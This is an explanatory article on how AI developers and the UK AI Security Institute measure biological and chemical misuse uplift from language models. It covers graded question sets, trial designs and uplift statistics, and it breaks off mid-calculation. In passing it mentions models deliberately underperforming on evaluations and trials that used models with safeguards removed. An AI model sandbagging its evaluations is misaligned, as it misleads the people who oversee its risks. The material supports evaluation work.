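# Textbook, research-paper and laboratory-experience knowledge in judging biological and chemical misuse risk from language models

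## What uplift means and why the source of an answer might matter

Biology and chemistry are dual-use sciences. The knowledge and equipment that produce vaccines and fertilisers could also help someone who wants to hurt people. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes the World Health Organization on technologies that are "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, change this problem because they answer technical questions for anyone who asks and explain the answers at whatever level the person needs. Governments and AI developers therefore test whether a model could help someone misuse either science, and try to judge how much it would help.

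According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that general-purpose models can lower barriers to harmful work, for example by helping to troubleshoot experiments, but that practical obstacles leave substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk. Evaluators also cannot treat every good answer about biology as a danger sign, because a model without any knowledge that could be misused would be of little use to a medical student. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that the materials and technology of weapons work and ordinary research often overlap.

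One way to sort a language model's answers is by where else a person could have got them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in a set of test questions it described in May 2024. Textbook knowledge is common in textbooks and across the internet. Paper-specific knowledge is also public, but only in particular research papers. Laboratory-experience knowledge is normally held only by people who have done the work. A test like this, whose questions fall into levels, is called a graded evaluation, and here the levels reflect the source of the answer. The reasoning is that a model that recites a textbook adds little to what a library offers, while a model with a practised scientist's knowledge may add a good deal. Much of this depends on what "adds" means and how it could be measured.

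### Three kinds of evidence

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a set of questions that an evaluator gives to each model to count the correct answers. No human user takes part. In a planning trial, people do a written task at a computer, some with a model and some with only the internet, and graders compare the two groups' work. A wet-lab trial makes the same comparison with participants doing physical experiments in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes both kinds of trial as controlled studies because they examine effects on people as well as what a model can output.

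*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, ranks these methods by how convincing their results are. Arguments from first principles rank lowest, followed by question sets and then real-world trials. Only an actual incident or near miss would be more convincing. SecureBio estimates that a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial with enough participants to give a clear answer costs millions. Evaluators can rerun the questions on every new model, but might manage a large trial only once a year. However, SecureBio concedes that the relation between a question-set score and the potential for harm is poorly understood.

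If testers have drawn the best performance they can from a model on a question set and it still lacks some piece of knowledge, they have grounds for thinking that it does not pose the corresponding risk. A high score is weaker evidence that it does. In a trial that is short or uses a badly chosen task, a finding of no effect may only mean, in SecureBio's words, that "this design can't see the risk".

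A benchmark score also needs a point of comparison, and evaluators often use experts' scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own sub-areas on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about experiments that went wrong. Chan and colleagues give 43.8% for the leading model in that study. The model scored about twice as well as the experts, but nobody in the comparison used the model, so the two figures don't measure how much it would improve a virologist's or a beginner's score.

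Knowing how to do an experiment is different from being able to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge-based uplift, where a model helps someone describe or plan an experiment, from "real uplift", where it raises an untrained person's practical skill enough to perform a complex task competently. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes tests of whether a model knows how to do a step from tests of whether it can carry out the step independently. Even a wet-lab trial does not directly measure the risk of misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which also works on biological threats, observes that evaluations may assess a model, its safeguards or its effect on human performance, but that none of them directly measures biological risk.

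### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is the comparison against which a study measures its result. If p₀ is the share of people who succeed at baseline and p₁ is the share who succeed with the model, then uplift is p₁ ÷ p₀ as a ratio, or p₁ − p₀ as a difference in percentage points.

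Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that shows how much the choice of measure matters. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a common, harmless laboratory task that took about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Participants could try again if they failed, and a chemical analysis at the end checked whether they had made the intended product.

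| What counts as success | Internet only | Model and internet | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 40 points |
| Finishing within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Analysis confirms the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 20 points |

The ratio ranges from 1.3 to 3, even though the people and the model are the same in every row. None of these figures is strong evidence about o1, because with five people in a group, one person's result changes the rate by 20 percentage points, and staff also helped participants who got stuck.

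Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ p₀ and the difference can never exceed 1 − p₀. If three in five people succeed without the model, the ratio is only 1.67 even when everyone succeeds with it. Uplift is hard to see on easy tasks, which is why Romero-Severson and colleagues want future trials to use tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish. But if the baseline is close to zero, a few successes with the model produce a very large ratio, and if it is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.

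Readers can easily lose track of which measure a figure uses. AISI has reported that models reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Taken alone, that phrase could describe two very different results: a score up to 1.6 times the experts' or one up to 60 points higher.

Researchers also choose different baselines. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The interviewees described comparison groups with basic internet search, with other software, and with access to human experts. A model that seems impressive compared with a search engine may seem ordinary compared with a human expert. The paper uses "control" for the comparison group within a study and "baseline" for a reference point across studies, while Frontier Model Forum's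 *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* treats the terms as nearly the same.

The same choice appears in developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The wording of another developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools" but does not define "material". The gains of successive models add up against a fixed 2021 baseline, whereas a baseline of whatever is public today rises with each release, so a long run of small gains might never register. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues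 interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers at RAND use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. It also finds that Anthropic uses the word in much the same way as the UK institute, without a methodological definition, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also implies that access to a model helps, although a trial may find no effect or a harmful one. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a template for any claim: who the people were, what access they had, which outcome was measured, how large and how uncertain the effect was, what it was compared with, and over what period.

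Without those details, a reader can badly misread estimates of uplift. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which access to a model did not significantly improve task completion, and a computer-based study in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They advise against comparing such estimates directly because the studies measured different kinds of work.

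### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a project has three independent stages, finding information, planning and bench work, and that a person gets through them with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The person has to pass all three, so the chance of finishing is the product:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

That is 2%. Now suppose a model makes the information and the planning perfect and does nothing for the bench work:

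1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.10

Success rises from 2% to 10%, which is a fivefold gain, or eight percentage points. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. Perfect information alone would have raised success to 4%, and perfect planning alone to 5%. No improvement in information or planning can raise success above 10%, because the bench work still fails nine times in ten.

A trained person's chances might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. With the same model's help, that person's overall chance rises from 48.6% to 60%. The ratio is only 1.2, but the difference is more than eleven points, larger than the novice's. Chan and colleagues make the general point that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start high, while even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

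Anterola and colleagues use the same multiplication in their risk model. They write that very large gains at the informational stages may not substantially raise the overall chance of success while other stages remain very unlikely to succeed. They caution that this conclusion rests on an assumption about structure, not on a measurement. They also point out that the stages need not be independent, because the multiplication is exact as long as each figure is the chance of passing a stage given success at all the earlier ones.

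The invented example assumes independence, so the bench figure stays at 0.1 whatever happens in the earlier steps. In real work, a better plan might make the bench work easier, and a model that could diagnose failed experiments might raise the figure directly. If the figure were 0.3, the ceiling would be 30%. The example is reassuring only to the extent that a model cannot raise the bench figure, which is a large part of why evaluators care whether models can answer questions that normally take laboratory experience.

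### The argument in premises

The case for grading questions by the source of their answers runs as follows.

1. Textbook answers are open to anyone.
2. Uplift counts only what a model adds to the resources people already have.
3. Answers in specific papers are public, but finding them costs skill and time.
4. Answers from laboratory experience are mostly unwritten, so a person without a model would have to do the work or know someone who has.
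5. So a model's correct answers at the two higher levels are stronger evidence of risk than its correct answers to textbook questions.

Textbook answers are open to anyone only if the least trained person the evaluator is worried about can find them, understand them, recognise which source to trust and combine facts from different chapters. If that person cannot do these things alone but can with a model, the model has added something, even though every fact was already in print.

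Uplift, almost by definition, counts only what a model adds to what people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models whose weights anyone can download, and calls the extra danger over existing technology "marginal risk". It gives the example of a model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia, which only duplicates an existing risk. The comparison is useful only if the baseline matches what people would otherwise use, which may be a search engine, a colleague or another model. Faster access to a public fact is also an addition if it changes how many people succeed.

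The premise about specific papers holds only if searching is hard enough to stop or delay people who have ordinary search tools, and if the model removes that difficulty rather than moving it elsewhere. An expert has already chosen the relevant details in a test question, but a beginner has to notice that there is a question to ask and then judge whether the reply is right.

The premise about experience requires that experienced people can give these answers when asked, and that the answers rarely reach print or the internet. If a model has nonetheless picked them up from scattered text, an ordinary searcher must have had little chance of doing the same. The premise cannot rest on knowledge that nobody can express, because an examiner who marks an answer as correct has already put that answer into words. Tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holders find hard to write down or teach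 in words, therefore overlaps with laboratory-experience knowledge but is not the same thing.

The four premises alone do not establish the conclusion. A correct answer is good evidence of risk only if models that give real help produce it more often than models that do not. Textbook questions do not provide that evidence if every competent model gets them right. Harder questions provide it only if the scores reflect ability. SecureBio lists several sources of error: scores can be too high because answers leaked into the training data, or too low because of weak prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model. The conclusion also requires that people can get the answers from the model and act on them, and that the answers address something that was holding those people back. In the invented example, a model could answer every paper-specific question and still improve only the first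 two numbers.

Success at a task is only one part of risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. For biology, they give no values for the number of attempts or the harm, and they judge the available evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

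## The UK AI Security Institute's graded questions

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. AISI's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber-attack skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous work on computers, and resistance to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to its *Fourth progress report*, AISI had run the tests the month before on five publicly available language models. It did not name the models or their developers, and called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five are now long out of date, so the design of the test is of more interest than the scores.

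Experts wrote more than 600 questions for the chemistry and biology part. AISI kept them private, which makes it less likely that a model's training data included the answers.

### The four areas

AISI divided the questions into four areas and recruited human experts to answer them for comparison.

| Area | AISI's definition | Experts who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology | Answers are common in biology textbooks and widely mentioned online | Two for each question |
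| Advanced biology | Answers require knowledge from specific biology papers or laboratory experience | Eleven, each taking some of the questions |
| Advanced chemistry | Answers require knowledge from specific chemistry papers or laboratory experience | Three for each question |
| Automating biology | Questions about automating or outsourcing biology, whose answers require a detailed understanding of laboratory robots or cloud laboratories | Three for each question |

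A cloud laboratory is a facility that runs experiments for customers who send in their instructions over the internet.

The questions resemble what someone might type into a chatbot while doing scientific work. Some imitate a novice looking for information, and others an expert who wants to work faster. The expert questions are hard because they concern niche topics or use a lot of jargon. The novice questions can be hard because they often contain a misconception that the model has to notice. For example, a novice might ask which antibiotic cures a cold (a harmless question that is not from the set). It is textbook knowledge that antibiotics don't work against cold viruses, but a model that responds by naming an antibiotic gets the question wrong.

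Where an answer can be found is different from how difficult the question is, even in the basic area. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, two of the institute's researchers, warn against "exam-like" wording and prefer questions that a simple internet search would not easily answer. That preference seems to conflict with the basic area, where answers are by definition widely mentioned online. Asking about a misconception is one way to satisfy both conditions, since the correct fact may be widely available online even if the confused question is not.

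### Marking the answers

Models and experts both answered in open text. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that a model can reach the right option by ruling out the others, and that open questions are closer to how people use a chatbot. The answers they work with are usually 100 to 400 words long. For each question, the writers prepare guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. Partial credit lets them see that a model is getting close before it earns full marks.

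Having experts mark every answer would cost too much, so AISI had a language model do the marking and checked a sample of its grades against those of human experts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement two markers would reach by luck. Let p₀ here be the share of answers on which they agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each gave out their usual mix of grades at random. Then:

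κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

AISI's human graders agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The automated grader's kappa with the humans was only 0.52.

To illustrate the gap, suppose every marker grades 50% of answers as correct, 30% as partly correct and 20% as incorrect. Two markers would then agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of answers. A kappa of 0.8 would mean that they agree on about 88% of answers, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean about 70%.

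The automated grader and the humans disagreed often, mostly over what counted as partly correct. In less than 1% of cases, the grader gave full marks to an answer that humans had called incorrect. This makes it fairly reliable for showing that a model knows something, but much less reliable for fine comparisons between models.

AISI said in the same post that it had already improved the grader. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen later reported values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Part of the gain over 0.52 may come from the change of statistic, because alpha can treat confusing "correct" with "partly correct" as a smaller error than confusing "correct" with "incorrect", and near misses were the old grader's main weakness. The researchers also have experts mark about 50 answers per question set from each new AI system, because a grader that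 works on a weak model's answers may not work on a stronger one's. RAND, an American research organisation, had a similar concern about its own tool. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before they could draw firm conclusions.

### The 2024 results

AISI found that, overall, most of the models performed about as well as the human experts. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and took up to an hour over each question. Green was marginally weaker than the experts (p < 0.05), and Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts or the other models (p < 0.001). Every model got some questions right in every area, and basic biology was the easiest.

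The result for Yellow is statistically the stronger of those two, but it concerns the grade on which the automated marker and the humans disagreed. The p-value is calculated from the grades as given, so a small value does not rule out the possibility that the automated marker tended to mark down Yellow's writing style. The broader finding that several models were close to expert level depends less on the boundary between grades.

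Performance also varied by topic, which the averages do not show. On advanced biology questions that asked for ideas, Purple did better than the experts by combining very specific knowledge with some creativity. On questions about writing code for laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that do not exist.

### What the levels can and cannot separate

The models did best in the area with textbook answers, as anyone who grades questions by source would expect. The rest of the design helps less in testing the argument that the three kinds of knowledge carry different risk.

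The main problem is that AISI's definitions of advanced biology and advanced chemistry include knowledge from either papers or laboratory experience. The two kinds of knowledge are signs of risk for different reasons. On an advanced set of 100 questions, half from papers and half from experience, a model could score 60 by answering 30 of each correctly, or by answering all 50 from papers and only ten from experience. For someone worried about misuse, these would be very different models.

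The test has no basic chemistry area, so it cannot show whether chemical knowledge from papers and laboratories is harder for a model than that from textbooks. A gap between scores in basic biology and advanced chemistry could come from the level or the subject. The area on automating biology is defined by topic rather than by the source of the knowledge. The details of a laboratory robot, for example, might be in a public manual, a paper or a technician's memory.

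AISI also does not test a model the way the imagined user would use it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that ideally they would test each model several times, each time using only the techniques that a particular kind of user would realistically have. In practice they test it once, with whatever tools and prompting work best, to estimate the most a highly skilled user could get from it. A question may therefore be worded as a novice would ask it while the model answering it has had help that no novice would know how to give, so a high score on novice questions is not an estimate of what novices would get. The researchers acknowledge that testing once is a compromise, though it is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model.

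AISI described its chemistry and biology tests as "focused on knowledge retrieval" and said it wanted to move on to testing longer scientific planning and execution. It was also starting trials in which people work with and without a model. "Retrieval" may slightly understate what the tests measured, given what AISI said about Purple's creativity. But the tests did not require a model to complete a project, and nobody used a model's answers to do anything. AISI said that its work gave no assurance that a model was either "safe" or "unsafe".

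### The later question sets

In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together results from two years of testing. Its general chemistry and biology scores come from two private sets, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, with more than 280 open-ended questions each. The questions cover experiment design, the output of computational tools, laboratory techniques and general knowledge.

| | Biology QA | Chemistry QA |
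|---|---|---|
| Experts' score | 38% | 48% |
| Release date of the first model to beat the experts | First quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Highest possible score as a multiple of the experts' | 2.6 | 2.1 |

AISI calculates the lead of up to 60% over the experts by dividing each model's score by the experts' score. The best biology result is 1.6 times the expert baseline of 38%, which is a score of about 61%, or 23 percentage points higher. The models it tested in 2022 scored about 0.6 times the baseline, or roughly 23%.

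A lead of 23 points is too large to be explained by AISI's choice of questions, because with 280 questions the standard error of a score near 60% is at most about three points. The comparison between biology and chemistry is less reliable. AISI describes chemistry as "quickly catching up" with biology, but its chemistry experts also scored higher than its biology experts, which leaves models less room to outperform them. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% above the biology experts in relative terms, but only 27% above the chemistry experts. Some of the apparent lag in chemistry may therefore come from the higher expert baseline.

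The expert score also depends on who the experts were. AISI used people with PhDs in relevant topics "or equivalent professionals", such as those with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a great deal about biological risk without having spent much time in a laboratory. Even among working scientists, an average score is a poor guide to what the right specialist knows. Ten scientists might each specialise in a different field, and answer every question in their own field and 31% of the rest correctly. If the questions were spread evenly across the ten fields, the group would average 38%, although at least one of them would know the answer to each question. A model that scored 61% would beat each scientist overall but could still score lower than each of them in that scientist's own field. This is a particular problem for questions about laboratory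 experience, because the natural comparison is with someone who has done that work.

The later sets separate knowledge by source even less than the 2024 test does. AISI publishes one figure for each subject, plus a separate score for a subset of troubleshooting questions. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the rise in scores since 2022 came from textbook facts and how much from papers or laboratory know-how.

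The published scores cover models released up to October 2025. According to the appendix to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they may understate what those models could do, since AISI often could not fine-tune them (train them further on a chosen subject) and did not give them as much computing time per answer as possible. AISI does not seem to have published newer figures. The list of posts on its website, which ran to 26 October 2026, has no title announcing a second trends report or new scores on the question sets. Its recent public work on biology takes a different form. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes one project that gives models a long technical task instead of questions. AISI also shares findings directly with AI companies and governments, so it may still be testing models without publishing the results.

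### After models pass the experts

The best model on Biology QA outscored the experts but earned only 61% of the available credit, so the questions could still separate better models from worse ones. However, they could no longer offer reassurance about the best models. A set like this works best as a rule-out test, because a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. The best models have outscored the experts since 2024, and another score above the experts' still doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous.

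A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI writes that the publicly described biorisk benchmarks "have all rapidly saturated". These include some whose designers worked hard to capture practical laboratory skill. Epoch AI finds it hard to be certain what the saturation implies for risk, because benchmarks leave out so much of real work. SecureBio, which publishes its own scores on a dashboard, also reports that leading models have overtaken human experts and are still improving.

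Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows why old questions lose their value. The method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance P that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The question gives about a fifth as much information at a 95% chance, and about a twenty-fifth as much at 99%. A question that no model can answer is just as uninformative.

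RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the method to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many of the tasks no longer give useful information about models, but a group of harder ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk. If that is right, an overall average is a bad way to follow progress, because many easy questions that every model answers correctly will dilute the gains on difficult ones.

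A question about an obscure paper may be harder for a model than one about a routine bench problem that thousands of people have discussed online, so the hard tasks are not necessarily the ones whose answers come from a laboratory. To find out which kind of knowledge was still improving, an evaluator would have to label each question with both the source of its answer and its measured difficulty. AISI's published categories do not allow this.

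A high score on the questions also doesn't show that a model would be useful in a laboratory. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the 2025 results, AISI says that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" for a model to match the support a PhD researcher gives, so it also tests protocol writing and troubleshooting. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen likewise say that a full assessment should always combine question sets with longer tasks or controlled trials. They advise evaluators to agree in advance with the officials or companies who will read the results on whether beating a given group of people would be cause for concern. They also note that even instructions as good as an expert's may need a further test of whether they help anyone do the real task better.

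An easy level is still useful for testing models that are not at the frontier or that have deliberately limited knowledge. AISI mentions early evidence that developers can remove some harmful material from a model's training data without losing the benign abilities, although it remains unclear how precisely this works in practice. An evaluator checking such a model would hope to find that its score on more specialised material had fallen but its textbook score had not. Seeing this requires separate scores for each level rather than a single total for biology.

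## Textbook knowledge

Textbook answers seem to be the least worrying thing a model can provide, since they are already public. In January 2024 a US commission on biotechnology and national security concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes the commission's reason, which was that the models "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. Some AI laws exempt information that is already public for similar reasons.

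Supporters of this view can also cite the rarity of biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database that lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI reports that risky biological information was easier to find online than its researchers had expected, and infers that other obstacles probably explain why attacks are so rare. If so, a model that makes the information easier to get removes an obstacle that was stopping few people.

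This inference is weaker than it looks because attacks might be rare for a different reason, which is that few people want to carry them out. In that case, the historical record is little evidence of how hard the information is to use. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been too few cases to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. A planning trial can test this more directly.

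### Two early trials

RAND and OpenAI both published planning trials in January 2024. RAND's trial, run by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, had 45 participants in 15 teams of three. Each team played a malicious group and had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. The main comparison used 12 teams and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others also had one of two unnamed language models.

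Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND then calculated an overall viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula scores uneven plans lower than an ordinary average would. A plan that scored 1 for biology and 9 for operations would get a 3 instead of a 5.

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks. Graders scored the answers for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the necessary details), without knowing who had used the model.

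| Trial and participants | Measure | Change with a model |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 12 main teams | Viability, 1 to 9 | −0.22 |
| OpenAI, experts | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | +0.88 |
| OpenAI, experts | Completeness, 1 to 10 | +0.82 |
| OpenAI, students | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | +0.25 |
| OpenAI, students | Completeness, 1 to 10 | +0.41 |

Neither study found a statistically significant difference. In RAND's trial, no team produced a plan the judges considered satisfactory, with or without a model. The models dated from 2023, so the results are very weak evidence of what a current model would do.

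Even for the models of 2023, the null results are only limited evidence that access to a model did not help. RAND's p-value was 0.64, but the trial had only 12 teams, so its estimate was very uncertain. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The trial therefore could not exclude an improvement of nearly a quarter over the internet-only teams' average score of 3.52.

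OpenAI's result depends partly on a statistical correction. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the model makes no difference. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which for 20 tests would lower it from 0.05 to 0.0025. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and made no correction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that this was the critics' main objection. The correction is a normal precaution when a study has many outcomes, but it makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI writes that for tests of dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

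The models' safeguards also affected both trials. One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 meant not to refuse, while the students used the ordinary version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain may therefore reflect their training, the less restricted model or both. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison because its students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

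### A dispute about weak evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by researchers at universities, research institutes and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, argues that claims of danger from access to information rest on immature evidence. It reviews four studies: the RAND and OpenAI trials, a 2023 classroom exercise with no internet-only group, and Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without fully describing its method or saying whether the result was statistically significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. The paper found no experiment that linked better access to information to success at the later practical stages. It recommends that researchers study the whole process instead of only a model's knowledge.

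These are good reasons to doubt a confident claim that the models of that time were dangerous, but they give weaker support for confidence that the models were safe. The paper concludes from a lack of statistically significant uplift that models do "not meaningfully increase the risk", but trials as small as RAND's cannot support that inference. It does limit its claim by calling AI-enabled biological harm a future risk and saying that to dismiss it "would be irresponsible".

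Epoch AI had similar doubts, writing in June 2025 that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But it thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule the danger out either. The disagreement is mostly about what to do when the evidence is poor. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls for better evidence before policymakers mandate such assessments, whereas Epoch AI accepts precautions in the meantime.

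Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the reassuring view more firmly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. RAND published their paper less than two years after its own null result. OpenAI's position also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk classification, and that it was especially concerned about users with little scientific training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, suggested that a model could be dangerous without providing new knowledge, saying in a statement quoted by Futurism, "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with."

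### Public information and usable information

RAND's own results suggest that not everyone can use public information equally well. Every team could search the internet, but the viability scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. Two extra teams, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, came last and third from last even though they had a model. The highest score went to another extra team, whose members knew language models well but had no background in biology. RAND attributed that team's biology score mainly to careful reading of published research rather than to the model. Its first place is doubtful because its plan skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the overall spread is hard to explain by access to information alone.

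A model might close some of this gap by correcting a user's misconceptions. Readers who misunderstand a textbook get no correction from it, and a search engine will often return pages that repeat the mistake in the query. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck.

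Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. People using Claude 4 models with safeguards removed scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. This is consistent with the models catching mistakes, although they might also have supplied better plans from the start. Outsiders can't check the scoring because Anthropic did not publish its rubric. Epoch AI also found the threshold for "significant additional risk" confusing, because it was a fivefold improvement on the internet-only score of 25%, which would be a score of 125%.

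A model can also tailor an explanation to the reader. For example, many chemistry textbooks define acidity with logarithms, but someone who has never learned logarithms can ask a chatbot to explain acidity without them. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer and searching for the pieces. His claim is plausible, but neither RAND nor OpenAI tested tailored explanations separately from other kinds of help, and Anthropic's account of its trial doesn't separate them either.

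The early trials give the least support to the idea that models save time. OpenAI found no reduction in time for experts or students, who took about 20 to 30 minutes per task. Participants with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages, so the model seems to have replaced some of their searching without making them faster. One RAND team said that its model "just saves time", while another thought that checking the answers might have cancelled out any benefit. A current model that makes fewer mistakes would need less checking, so the test is worth repeating, but the result is still unknown.

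A newer planning study shows that good explanations do not always lead to better results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear areas. Non-expert participants planned with public tools, planned with the model, or used the model to revise a plan they had already written without it. Reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. But the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological area, not in biology or chemistry.

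On harder written tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models could help people with limited training perform at or above expert level. Anterola and colleagues, who reviewed developers' reports and other test results, describe the gain in access to information as large and already close to the most that tests can measure. They describe the gain across the whole process as low and uncertain, and it has not risen steadily from one generation of models to the next. The premise that textbook answers add little is therefore probably wrong for current models when applied to how well people can find and use information, but it may still be right about the chance of completing a difficult physical project.

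### WMDP and the rule-out test

The best-known public test of this kind of knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology and 408 in chemistry. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found that parts of WMDP were among the three public benchmarks developers used most often to evaluate biorisk.

Epoch AI writes that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion", and that many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than real work. It suggests this may be because the benchmark was originally designed to help researchers develop ways of making a model "unlearn" hazardous information, and for that it is enough to check whether a model still knows a set of facts. WMDP is also further from real use than AISI's basic biology questions because it is multiple-choice, while AISI's questions require written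 answers.

Models now get nearly all the questions on such tests right, which Transformer does not find very concerning on its own.

Failing a textbook test would be much more informative, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could give dangerous help. Suppose also that 99% of models that could give such help would pass the test, and so would 90% of models that could not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

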